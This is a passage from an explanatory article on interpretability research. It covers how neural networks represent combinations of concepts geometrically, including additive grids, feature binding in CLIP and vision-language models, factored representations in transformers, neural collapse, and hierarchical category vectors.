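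The theorem assumes that each concept has two values and that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment, trains the classifiers to give the right answers high probability. If $z_c$ is the vector for combination $c$, and $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ are vectors for the two values of concept $i$, then the three requirements imply

$$z_c = \sum_i u_{i,c_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad\text{for } i \neq j$$

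The first equation is the additive model from the kinship grid with no remainder. In the second, the colour step is perpendicular to the shape step.

Even when colour and shape combine additively, a colour classifier can fail on a combination it hasn't seen. Suppose the red circle is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (4, 0), the red square at (3, 2) and the blue square at (7, 2). These positions are perfectly additive, since changing red to blue always adds (4, 0) and changing a circle to a square always adds (3, 2). Suppose also that the classifier is trained on everything except the red square. When a straight boundary can separate the examples, gradient descent tends towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The red circle is the only red example and the blue circle is the closest blue point to it, so the boundary runs halfway between them, where the first coordinate is 2. The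 red square has a first coordinate of 3, so the classifier labels it blue.

A classifier with a tilted boundary could read colour perfectly from these vectors, since the score $2x - 3y$ is 0 for both red objects and 8 for both blue ones, but gradient descent doesn't find this boundary from the three training examples. If the squares were at (0, 2) and (4, 2), the two steps would meet at a right angle, and a classifier trained the same way would label all four objects correctly. The need for right angles therefore comes from how the classifiers learn.

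The proof starts from the requirements and works back to this geometry. For two concepts, it goes as follows:

1. There are four permitted training sets of three objects, and each object is the only example of its colour in one of them. The boundary with the widest gap always has the lone example at its edge. The proof sets the score there to +1 for blue and −1 for red.
2. By stability, the scores are the same for all four training sets. Every blue object therefore scores exactly +1 and every red one −1, whatever its shape. The same argument gives every circle a shape score of +1 and every square −1.
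3. Suppose the red circle is the lone red example. The shortest step from it to the blue side ends somewhere between the blue circle and the blue square. If it ended even slightly towards the square, it would lower the shape score. When the blue circle is the lone blue example, the shortest step to the red side is the exact reverse, so it would have to raise the shape score. That is impossible, because the blue circle already has the highest shape score. The step must therefore lead straight from the red circle to the blue circle.
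4. The boundary determines this step, so it is the same for squares, which makes the grid additive. The colour step doesn't change the shape score, so it is at right angles to the direction that the shape classifier reads. That direction is also the direction of the shape step.

The converse holds too. Under the same conditions, an additive grid with perpendicular steps guarantees that the classifiers generalise.

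The theorem depends mainly on stability, which is a very strong requirement. No real classifier gives identical probabilities after training on different examples. Uselis and colleagues show that without stability, classifiers can be right about every combination even if the vectors have no additive structure. The theorem also treats the network's vectors as fixed, whereas a real network learns them, usually once and from one dataset. So the "requires" in the paper's title applies to an idealised learner, and whether real networks approach this geometry has to be measured.

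A second result concerns how much room the concepts need. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, so they need three dimensions. In general, $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. Ten sizes can share one direction if they sit at the positions 1 to 10 along it. For an object at position $c$, the classifier can give size $j$ the score

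$$2jc - j^2 = c^2 - (j-c)^2$$

which is highest when $j = c$.

### How close trained networks come

Uselis and colleagues measured several versions of CLIP and of two other families of vision network, SigLIP and DINO, using three sets of pictures, each containing every combination of its features. One set, dSprites, combines 10 colours, 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 orientations and 10 positions along each of two axes. That makes 180,000 pictures, which a perfect grid would describe with 49 vectors.

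For each value of a concept, they averaged the vectors of all pictures that share it, then subtracted the average for the concept. Two values of different concepts, such as a colour and a shape, had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, ignoring signs, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. In an untrained network, the average was 0.32, or about 71 degrees, so training seems to move the concepts towards right angles. They are still further from right angles than random directions would be, which have an average cosine of only about 0.03 in 768 dimensions, the size of one of the CLIP models.

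Two values of the same concept had an average absolute cosine of 0.53 to 0.55. This is partly a result of centring the vectors. If a concept has two values, their centred vectors always point in opposite directions, which gives an absolute cosine of 1, and three equally long vectors give an average of 0.5. The figure means more for concepts with ten values, which would average only 0.11 if their vectors spread out evenly in nine dimensions. The networks represented ordered concepts, such as size or position, with at most four principal components and often with one or two, while unordered concepts used more.

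The results for additivity are weaker. Uselis and colleagues kept only the directions that the classifiers use and rescaled them to vary equally, so that one dominant concept couldn't inflate the score. The sum of the value vectors then explained 40 to 60% of the variation, compared with 12 to 42% in the random baseline. Roughly half of the variation in trained networks therefore depends on particular combinations of values or on something outside the grid.

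To test generalisation, they trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. In all three collections, networks with more additive vectors tended to recognise the new combinations better, and the untrained network scored low on both additivity and accuracy. The trend held for other training set sizes but flattened where most networks were nearly perfect. The two measures aren't fully independent, because additivity is measured along directions taken from the same classifiers. A network whose classifiers learn poor directions could score low on both for that reason alone.

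### Thirty-six coloured shapes

The classifiers in these tests were added by the researchers. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures themselves, so their vectors can be compared with their own mistakes. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They obtained a vector for each combination of six colours and six shapes, using three methods:

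- The first method trains a classifier to detect, say, a red square, and uses the direction it learns.
- The second keeps only the part of each classifier direction that lies in the top ten principal components of all 36. Ten is the number a perfect grid would need, with five dimensions for six colours and five for six shapes.
- The third averages the model's activations for pictures of a single red square in many positions and subtracts the overall average.

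They tested the vectors by trying to turn one object into another. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the vectors for a red square and a blue triangle, both of length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h\cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

This removes however much of the red square the activation contains and adds the same amount of blue triangle. The swap counted as a success if the model reported the blue triangle, stopped reporting the red square and still described a third object correctly.

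| Source of the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Classifiers, ten components | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

A direction that detects a red square is evidently not always one the model uses. Averaged vectors worked best in two models and also transferred to photographs. In 85 to 96% of attempts, colour vectors averaged from artificial pictures changed the colour the models reported, for example from red to blue for a flower.

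The similarity between two of the 36 vectors depended on whether the objects shared a feature, and hardly at all on which colour or shape it was. A grid would produce this pattern. Suppose that colour and shape are perpendicular and each contribute half of a vector's squared length, and that the six vectors for each feature are centred and evenly spread. Any two of those six then have a cosine of −1/5, so objects that share only a colour or only a shape have a similarity of 0.5 − 0.5/5 = 0.4, and objects that share neither have −0.2. In the real models, same-colour and same-shape pairs formed separate groups, so the two features didn't count equally, but both groups were clearly separate from the pairs that shared neither.

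With a larger set of 100 hues, the vectors were unevenly spread around a bent loop, with the greens close together.

The grouping also can't show that a red square is only red plus square. If 40% of each vector's squared length were specific to its own combination of colour and shape, and unrelated to everything else, the similarities would shrink to 0.24 and −0.12, but the pattern would be the same. This extra part matters once a picture contains two objects.

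### Two objects in one picture

Let a scene's vector be the sum of the vectors for its features. Then

$$\underbrace{u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{circle}}}_{\text{red circle}}+\underbrace{u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{square}}}_{\text{blue square}} \;=\; \underbrace{u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{circle}}}_{\text{blue circle}}+\underbrace{u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{square}}}_{\text{red square}}$$

The two scenes have the same vector, so no classifier can tell them apart. Psychologists use the term "binding problem" for the task of keeping track of which features belong together, and a grid that is perfect for single objects fails completely at this task.

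Using the similarities from the ideal grid, the evidence for a purple heart in a picture with a purple heart and a blue star adds up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A picture with a purple star and a blue heart gives the same total, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If 40% of each vector belongs to the combination of colour and shape, the totals become 0.88 and 0.48, and the difference of 0.4 equals the combination's share.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) report in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP has such a part. They computed a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging CLIP's vectors over all scenes that contain it. The sum of two object vectors nearly reproduces the vector of a scene with both objects. The table gives the share of variance that these sums explain. The second figure in each cell comes from estimates that take the object's position into account.

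| Sum of | Captions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Object vectors | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
| Feature vectors | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |

Features alone explain most of the variance in captions, but in pictures they do so only when position is included as a feature. The part that belongs to whole objects is smaller but contains the information needed to bind features into objects. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the feature vectors from the scenes, new classifiers could hardly recognise any feature (5 to 6% accuracy) but still identified the objects in 85% of pictures and 99% of captions.

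Yet CLIP is bad at matching a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere to the right caption when the other caption swaps the colours. Uselis and colleagues propose that this is because CLIP has no general rule for the extra part. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the features in a scene, then tested the predictions on scenes made up of new objects. Once the training data covered more than 30% of the objects, they could identify the right features from the predicted vectors over 80% of the time. For pictures, they could never identify the right objects more than 20% of the time. If CLIP has more or less memorised the vector for "red cube", its picture and caption halves may have memorised different things, and nothing makes their vectors match for a colour of cube that wasn't in the training data. Two other prediction methods gave a similar result, but the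 results would look the same if CLIP had a rule too complicated for any of the methods to learn.

What a model needs beyond the sum, on this account, is an interaction between features that follows a simple rule. The simplest candidate is multiplication:

$$\text{scene} \approx \sum_{\text{objects}} \left(u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}}\right) + \sum_{\text{objects}} v_{\text{colour}} \odot v_{\text{shape}}$$

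The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors number by number. Suppose each vector has just one number, with red and circle as +1 and blue and square as −1. A scene with a red circle and a blue square gives (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2, while a scene with a blue circle and a red square gives (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2, so the two scenes now have different values. The rule also covers combinations that were not in the model's training data, because it needs only the vectors for the separate features.

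Uselis and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on artificial scenes to test whether they could learn such a rule. With 400 possible objects, the networks had to be trained on about half of them before they could bind the features of new ones. With 2,500 or more, about 30 to 40% was enough, and accuracy came close to 100%. Formulas with products could reproduce this ability, but sums of feature vectors could not.

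The best-fitting formula multiplied the features of both objects together, with one vector for each feature when it belongs to the first object and another when it belongs to the second. Without these separate vectors, the two scenes would again get the same value, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. The formula may therefore fit well partly because it records that red belongs to the first object, without tying red directly to circle.

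Among about 500 of these networks, the formula best described those that generalised best, although this correlation doesn't show that the products cause the generalisation. When applied to CLIP, the same formula recovered features but almost no objects, which supports the idea that CLIP lacks this kind of rule.

### Can geometry predict mistakes?

Vision-language models represent a picture with many vectors rather than one. The three that Savietto and colleagues tested receive 256 vectors for different parts of a picture, so they could in principle use location to keep a purple star apart from a blue heart. They still make mistakes that look like binding failures. The team showed the models pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. For each picture, the team found the object whose vector was most similar to the purple heart's, then grouped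 the pictures by this similarity.

As the similarity rose, the models became more likely to miss the purple heart when it was there (correlations between similarity and accuracy of −0.90 to −0.97) and to report one when it wasn't (−0.69 to −0.88). These correlations come from group averages, which hide the variation between single pictures, so they don't measure how well the vectors predict any one answer.

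Because the similarities fall mainly into three groups, it is also unclear how much the vectors add to a count of shared features. The number of objects in a picture could matter too. Of the 35 other coloured shapes, 10 share a colour or a shape with the purple heart. If the shapes are chosen at random, the chance that a picture includes at least one of these 10 is 29% with one other object and 97% with ten. Crowded pictures are probably harder even without shared features, so the comparison should keep the number of objects fixed.

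In a second experiment, the models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to say which was most similar to another colour. Savietto and colleagues measured how far the model's preferred answer was ahead of the others, and predicted this lead from either the colour vectors or distances around the colour wheel. The vectors did better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the colour wheel. But the two were about equally good at predicting which square the model chose, at around 70% each, so the geometry is more informative about how confident a model is than about what it will answer.

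*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the idea to language models, where the parts to combine are facts instead of colours and shapes. A model may correctly answer "Who wrote *1984*?" and "When was George Orwell born?" but still fail on "When was the author of *1984* born?" Lu and colleagues recorded a model's activations for the two simple questions, subtracted the average activations for similar prompts, and measured the absolute cosine between the results. They predicted that the model would fail the combined question more often when this value was larger.

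The reasoning differs from that behind the theorem about classifiers. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. It can still recover them exactly if only a few are active at once and there is no noise. Noise makes overlapping features harder to separate.

The prediction held for Llama 3.2 3B, with a correlation of −0.855 between overlap and accuracy, again using grouped questions. An OLMo and a Qwen model showed similarly strong relationships. The model could answer both parts of every question separately, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

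Lu and colleagues also compared English versions of facts with the subspaces for other languages. Greater overlap was associated with more wrong answers in nearly every case, but not for Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. They suggest that this bilingually trained model may store facts directly in Chinese and so have nothing to combine.

These are also correlations, and some kinds of question may be difficult for other reasons and also produce similar activations for their two parts. Researchers could test whether the overlap causes the errors by moving the two activations apart inside the model and checking whether it then answers the combined question correctly.

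## Artificial data whose hidden factors are known

Most of the networks in the tests with coloured shapes learned from ordinary pictures and text, and nobody has a list of the properties such a network should have learned. If a grid fits badly, the network may have no grid or a different one. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers can train a network from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know which hidden factors produced the data and how many dimensions a correct grid needs, so they can check a recovered grid against both.

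### When separate estimates are enough

A network that predicts a sequence has to estimate hidden factors from the sequence so far. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) works out when the network can estimate them separately.

Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours. Each evening, each of them is either at home or out, and each person's light is a good but imperfect clue to which. Ben tends to go out after seeing that Ann's light is off, so their whereabouts are correlated. But someone across the street who sees both lights every evening can still estimate each person's whereabouts separately, because Ben reacts only to Ann's light. Their whereabouts are conditionally independent given the lights, meaning that once the observer has taken the lights into account, learning where Ann is would reveal nothing more about Ben.

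Fog could make the observer's estimates of whether Ann and Ben are at home depend on each other. If the observer can see that exactly one light is on but not whose, learning that Ann is out makes it more likely that the light is Ben's and that he is at home.

On a clear evening, the lights might imply that Ann is at home with a probability of 0.9 and Ben with a probability of 0.2. Multiplying gives the probability of each combination:

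| | Ben at home | Ben out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at home | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Ann out | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A joint code stores this table, which takes three numbers because the four entries add up to 1. A factored code stores only 0.9 and 0.2. For $N$ factors with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ states, the two codes need

$$\text{joint: } d_1 d_2 \cdots d_N - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } (d_1 - 1) + \dots + (d_N - 1)$$

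dimensions. Two three-state factors need 8 or 4, and five need 242 or 10.

Shai and colleagues prove that the factored code loses no information if the estimates start out independent and each observation updates them separately. Adding up the rows and columns of the table gives 0.9 and 0.2, and multiplying these restores the table. On a foggy evening, the correct table isn't the product of its row and column totals. Many tables have the same totals, so the factored code represents them all the same way.

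The factored code loses no information, but it can be harder for a later layer to use. In the joint table, the probability that both neighbours are at home is a single entry, so a linear readout can read it directly. With the factored code, a later layer has to multiply 0.9 by 0.2, and no fixed weighted sum of the two estimates always equals their product.

### Five hidden processes behind 432 tokens

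For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues generated sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. Three of them have three states each. At each step, a three-state process stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits its new state's symbol with probability 0.6 or each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees the first state's symbol twice in a row becomes 60% and then 73% sure that the process is in that state. The other two processes emit one of four symbols and have no ordinary list of states, but as with the first three, two numbers are enough to describe what an observer knows about each.

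The team turned each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations of the five symbols into a single token and added a start marker, for a total of 433 tokens. The network received only these tokens, so nothing in its input showed that tokens 0 and 1, for example, share four of their five symbols. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with four layers and 120 numbers in each activation. Its only task was to predict the next token in sequences of eight.

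After training, a linear regression could recover the correct estimates for all five processes from the activations. This would be possible with either code, because adding up the rows and columns of a joint code to get the separate estimates is a linear operation. The number of dimensions, however, is evidence for the factored code. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, close to the 10 that the factored code needs, whereas a joint code would have needed 135 to reach 95%.

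An activation with 120 numbers is too small to hold the whole joint code, so a lack of space could have explained why the networks ended up close to the factored code. To test this, Shai and colleagues also trained networks with 480 numbers per activation, which is more than enough for the joint code, and these ended up close to the factored code too.

Shai and colleagues found the directions for each factor by varying the symbols of one process while keeping the other four fixed, subtracting the average activation for each fixed setting, and running PCA on what was left. The dimensions for the five factors added up to 14, compared with 12 for all of them together, so the subspaces share few directions. Dimension counts are a poor test of angles, though the team treats this result as a sign that the subspaces are nearly at right angles. Two lines that cross at 30 degrees span a plane, so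 their dimensions add up just as those of perpendicular lines do.

They also measured the angles directly. The overlap of two subspaces is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matched pairs of directions. The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. During training, it dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors, though only for the two strongest components of each factor. In a space of 120 dimensions, two random planes have an average overlap of only about 0.02, so a wide network gets near-right angles almost for free. That each factor ends up with its own plane is more informative.

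In a second version, each process also depended on the symbols of the processes before it, as Ben depended on Ann's light. This made the factors' values correlated, but the network still used about 10 dimensions. So a network can have a compact factored code even if the columns of the grid are correlated. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that influence each other. Their estimates also stay independent if they start independent. Transformers trained on such data developed separate linear representations of the two agents.

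Shai and colleagues didn't alter any activations, so their experiments don't show whether changing the activations in one factor's plane would affect the predictions about the other factors.

### Breaking the independence with noise

The team then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made the factored code inadequate. The network had no way to identify the genuine tokens, and this uncertainty makes the factors depend on one another.

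Take two yes-or-no factors that are equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and a token that reports "yes" for both. If 20% of tokens are random, the correct probabilities are as follows:

| | Both yes | Only the first yes | Only the second yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Factored code | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Each factor is "yes" with a probability of 0.9, and the factored code multiplies these probabilities. The error matters most when more evidence arrives. If the first factor turns out to be "no", the token must have been random, so the second factor is "yes" with a probability of only 0.5, but the factored code would still give 0.9.

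Shai and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to the factored code. With 10% or more, the network later gradually added dimensions, which improved its predictions. Even at 50% noise, the final activations were closer to the factored code than to the joint one.

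The paper concludes that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training favours this solution even when the data don't. A simpler explanation is that training often picks up the largest improvements first, and in these data the separate estimates provide most of the improvement in prediction, while the correlations add only a little. A better test would use data in which the separate estimates are useless, for example because the next symbol depends only on whether two hidden states match. If a network still formed separate estimates first, the case for a real bias would be much stronger.

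The results are weaker for recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running summary. A simple one with 32 numbers in its summary needed about 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, like the transformers. With 64 numbers it needed about 16, and the variance in an LSTM, a more elaborate type, was similarly spread out with only 32. All of them still needed far fewer than the joint code's roughly 135 dimensions, and regressions recovered all five factors, but the activations matched the predicted number of dimensions less closely.

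### A semantic layout that appears and then fades

A grid can also disappear when nothing is wrong with the data. In *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026), the inputs combine two colours with four shapes, and the network has to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Each of the 800 examples consists of a unique ID number, a shade of the colour (such as dark red) and a variant of the shape (such as small circle). The labels are eight unrelated tokens, so the correct answers don't show that a red circle is more like a red square than like a blue star.

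The team compared the similarities between last-layer activations with those predicted by two layouts. In a semantic layout, similarity depends on how many attributes two examples share. In the other, examples with the same label coincide and the eight labels are equally far apart. After about 30 passes through the data, the activations followed the semantic layout, in some networks almost perfectly. By 10,000 passes, they had moved towards equal spacing, an end state called neural collapse. The largest networks matched the semantic layout most closely early on and came closest to equal spacing later, so limited network size didn't cause the early layout.

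A simplified model shows why the semantic layout comes first. It gives every token a vector, adds up the vectors for an example and rescales the sum to a fixed length. In the first training step, an example moves towards the output vectors of the eight labels with weights of roughly

$$\delta + m\,s$$

where $m$ is the number of examples per label, $s$ is the number of attributes that the example shares with the label, and $\delta$ is 1 for the example's own label and 0 for the rest. With 100 examples per label, the weight is 201 for its own label, 100 for a label that shares its colour or shape, and 0 for one that shares neither. The vector for "red" changes with every red example, whereas the vector for an ID number changes with only one.

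Even after the network labels every example correctly, it can lower its error by becoming more confident. When the vectors have a fixed length, spacing them equally does this best. Zhao and colleagues found that without the rescaling step, the simplified model keeps its semantic layout to the end of training, so the collapse depends on that step.

Equally spaced labels would pass a common test for a grid. If we average the activations by colour and by shape, the step from red to blue is exactly at right angles to every step between shapes, as in a perfect grid. We can distinguish equally spaced labels from a grid with the additive model, which has 1 + 3 = 4 dimensions for two colours and four shapes. In a grid, these four dimensions explain all the variation between the labels. Eight equally spaced labels vary equally in seven dimensions, so the four explain only 4/7 of the variation, or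 57%.

### When in training to look for a grid

The fading was less complete in two other artificial languages. In one, 10 kinds of subject and 10 kinds of verb together determined the kind of object that could follow. In the other, the category of the last word depended on the structure of the sentence, and the semantic groups were still faintly visible at the end of training, especially in narrow networks. In the colour-shape language, equal spacing was most pronounced in the last layer, while earlier layers could still group examples by attribute. Someone who finds no grid in the last layer of a finished network should therefore also check earlier layers and, if possible, copies saved earlier in training.

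Whether a grid lasts probably depends on what the network has to predict. In the colour-shape language, each input has a single right answer and the network trains on the same 800 examples thousands of times, so it can keep lowering its error by pushing the labels apart. In the data from the five hidden processes, many next tokens are always possible and similar contexts have similar next-token probabilities, so moving the contexts equally far apart wouldn't help.

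Language models fall in between. Long passages almost never recur with different next words, which resembles the colour-shape language, but short phrases do. Models also usually don't train on the same text thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when a network trains only on fresh data. A full collapse seems less likely in that case, because a network can't lower its error on new text by memorising each example's label.

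### What a linear method can recover

Shai and colleagues compared activations with probabilities, but the output step of a language model works with logarithms. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With five independent symbols, the probability of a token is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

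$$\log p(\text{token}) = \log p_1(\text{symbol}_1) + \dots + \log p_5(\text{symbol}_5)$$

For two tokens that differ only in the first symbol, the other four terms cancel, so the difference between their scores depends only on the first process. This difference is a linear function of the final activation. Any network that predicts these data perfectly must therefore make each factor linearly readable from the final activation, whatever it does in earlier layers.

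Up to a constant, the log-probabilities of three symbols can be described with two numbers, and those of four symbols with three. The data has three factors with three symbols each and two factors with four, so the output needs 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. Shai and colleagues measured a similar number, 11, after the last layer, so the output's requirements partly explain why that number is low. A stronger sign of factoring is that the input embeddings of the 432 tokens also had only about 12 sizeable dimensions and grouped the tokens by their hidden symbols.

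Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, apply similar reasoning to ordinary text. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate both the context and the next word, and they derive the formula

$$f(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b$$

Here $f(x)$ is the final activation for a context $x$, and $\ell(x)$ lists the log-posteriors, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of each value of each concept after reading the context. The matrix $A$ mixes them together, and $b$ is a constant. The formula rests on three conditions:

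- The vectors for the possible next words are varied enough to span the whole activation space.
- The context leaves almost no doubt about any of the concepts.
- The probabilities of the concepts differ very little from one next word to another.

Here, near-certainty is enough, even without conditional independence. If the lights make it certain that Ann is at home and Ben is out, the table is a product however much the two influence each other. So even closely related attributes, such as a city's country and continent, could have separate terms in the formula.

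But near-certainty is a weaker substitute when working with logarithms. If the noise in the random-token example falls from 20% to 0.4%, the correct probability that both factors are "no" is 0.001, but multiplying the separate estimates gives 0.000004, which is 250 times too small. This factor grows as the noise shrinks, even though the observer becomes more certain.

The condition on next words causes a more serious problem. The proof uses it to show that an unwanted term vanishes, but the term that carries the concepts contains the same small differences between next words, so it vanishes too by the same argument. The proof doesn't show that it vanishes more slowly than the unwanted term, so the formula is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established fact about language models.

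If the hypothesis is right, a word's position along a concept's direction reflects confidence as well as content. For sex, the natural coordinate is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "male" to the probability of "female". *Uncle* would have a large positive value and *aunt* a large negative one. *Cousin*, which had no value in the kinship grid, would be close to zero if the context leaves the sex open.

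With examples that differ in only one concept, such as *actor* and *actress*, a linear classifier could recover this coordinate. Without labelled examples, there is an ambiguity even greater than the rotation problem. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$A\,\ell(x) = (AM^{-1})\,(M\,\ell(x))$$

so a set of thoroughly mixed concepts accounts for the activations just as well. Liu and colleagues choose between the solutions by assuming that only a few concept values are likely in any one context. They apply this preference to the probabilities and not to their logarithms, because a logarithm of zero means that the model is certain of a concept, not that the concept is absent.

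The tests used Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and 27 contrasts such as male–female or singular–plural. The best version of the method produced features that correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with the output of classifiers trained on each contrast, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Picking the best match among 32,768 features raises both figures. For a contrast with 50 word pairs, the best of 32,768 random features would reach about 0.4. The advantage over autoencoders suggests that working with logarithms helps, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

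### How far small networks speak for large ones

Shai and colleagues expect large models to factor too, because the joint code grows so quickly with the number of factors. For 20 factors with three states each, a joint code would need about 3.5 billion dimensions and a factored one only 40. No language model has activations with billions of numbers, which rules out a complete joint code. But a network could use an intermediate code that keeps the 20 separate estimates and adds the correlations within every pair of factors, with four dimensions for each of the 190 pairs. The total of 800 dimensions would easily fit into the 4,096 numbers of a Llama 2 7B activation.

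Such correlations are probably common in real text, because words are ambiguous. In a sentence about a "bank", the estimates for the topic and the setting depend on each other until the reader knows whether "bank" means a river bank. Language is therefore more like the noisy data than the clean data, and the noisy data led to a factored code with additional dimensions. Results from five equally complex, always active processes can't predict how many dimensions a language model adds.

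The experiments also don't show whether researchers could have found the factors without already knowing them. Both the regressions and the method of varying one process at a time depend on that knowledge, and Shai and colleagues say that finding such subspaces without it will take new tools. Their networks would be good for testing existing tools. A team could run PCA, SRF or a sparse autoencoder on the activations without being told about the five processes, then count how many of the planes it had found.

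## Animal categories, weekdays and months that do not fit a grid

The five hidden processes in the artificial data had a value at every step, but many real properties apply only to some members of a family. Goodenough called such families taxonomies. For example, a trout has no dog breed, so a "breed of dog" column in a table of animals would be mostly empty. Suppose a table covers mammals, birds and fish, with one column for the class and a separate column for each class's subdivisions. Each animal fills two of the four cells in its row. With nine classes, it would fill two of ten.

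A network can't leave a cell empty, because every activation has some position along every direction. Putting the trout at zero doesn't mark its cell as empty if the axis runs from one breed to another, because a cross between the two breeds would also be at zero.

Months cause a different problem. Each has a place in the year, but a column that runs from January to December puts those two months at opposite ends, even though January follows December.

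### A tree built from right angles

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose a geometry for concepts arranged in a tree. They look only at a language model's last step, which takes the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for each possible next token.

The vector for "animal" is defined by its effect. Adding it to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds, or between dogs and cats. If *dog* had a dot product of 3 with this vector and *cat* had 2, adding the vector would multiply the odds of *dog* against *cat* by $e$, or about 2.7. A perfect animal vector therefore has the same dot product with every animal word and zero with every other word.

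If such vectors exist for all the categories, Park and colleagues prove that they form right angles. With $\ell$ for a category's vector,

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}) = 0$$

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it, so the two vectors are not perpendicular. For example, animal could be at (2, 0, 0), mammal at (2, 1, 0) and bird at (2, 0, 1). Another step in a new direction leads from mammal to dog, and further steps lead from dog to the breeds. The vector for "trout" contains none of these steps.

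Sibling categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. A tetrahedron doesn't fit in a plane, so four categories need three dimensions. These dimensions don't form a grid of named columns, because nothing about a tetrahedron singles out one set of axes.

The right angles also depend on how one measures angles. For any invertible matrix $A$, activation $\lambda$ and output vector $\gamma$,

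$$\lambda \cdot \gamma = (A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma)$$

The model's scores stay the same whichever $A$ we use, but the angles between the output vectors change. Park and colleagues choose whitening, the rescaling to equal variation in all directions that Kozlowski and colleagues found to weaken the match with people's ratings:

$$g(y) = \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\bigr)$$

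Here $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for word $y$, and $\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ is the average output vector. Park and colleagues argued in an earlier paper that a suitable rescaling makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a speaker's language and a person's sex. They also argued that whitening can estimate this rescaling.

The researchers tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, estimating each category's vector from some of its words. If the theory is right, the category's remaining words should have a value of 1 along this vector, and words outside the category should have a value of 0. The averages for most noun categories were close to these values. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the remaining words no longer had values close to 1.

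### The same geometry for nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same right angles and simplices for categories of random words, and right angles even for opposites. They attribute these results to whitening in a high-dimensional space.

An idealised case shows why. Suppose whitening makes all the word vectors perpendicular, each with length one. The vector for a category of $n$ words is then simply the average of its words' vectors. Its dot product with each member is $1/n$, its dot product with every other word is zero, and its squared length is $1/n$. Take a parent category $P$ with $n$ words, of which $m$ also make up a child category $C$:

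$$\ell_P \cdot \ell_C = m \times \frac{1}{n} \times \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n} = |\ell_P|^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_P \cdot (\ell_C - \ell_P) = 0$$

This is the first of the right angles described above. The only assumption about meaning is that the child category's words are also on the parent's list, so the result holds equally for a category of *teapot*, *Tuesday* and *jazz* inside a larger one that adds *gravel*, *Peru* and *seven*. Categories with no words in common have perpendicular vectors, so the vectors of any set of such categories form a simplex.

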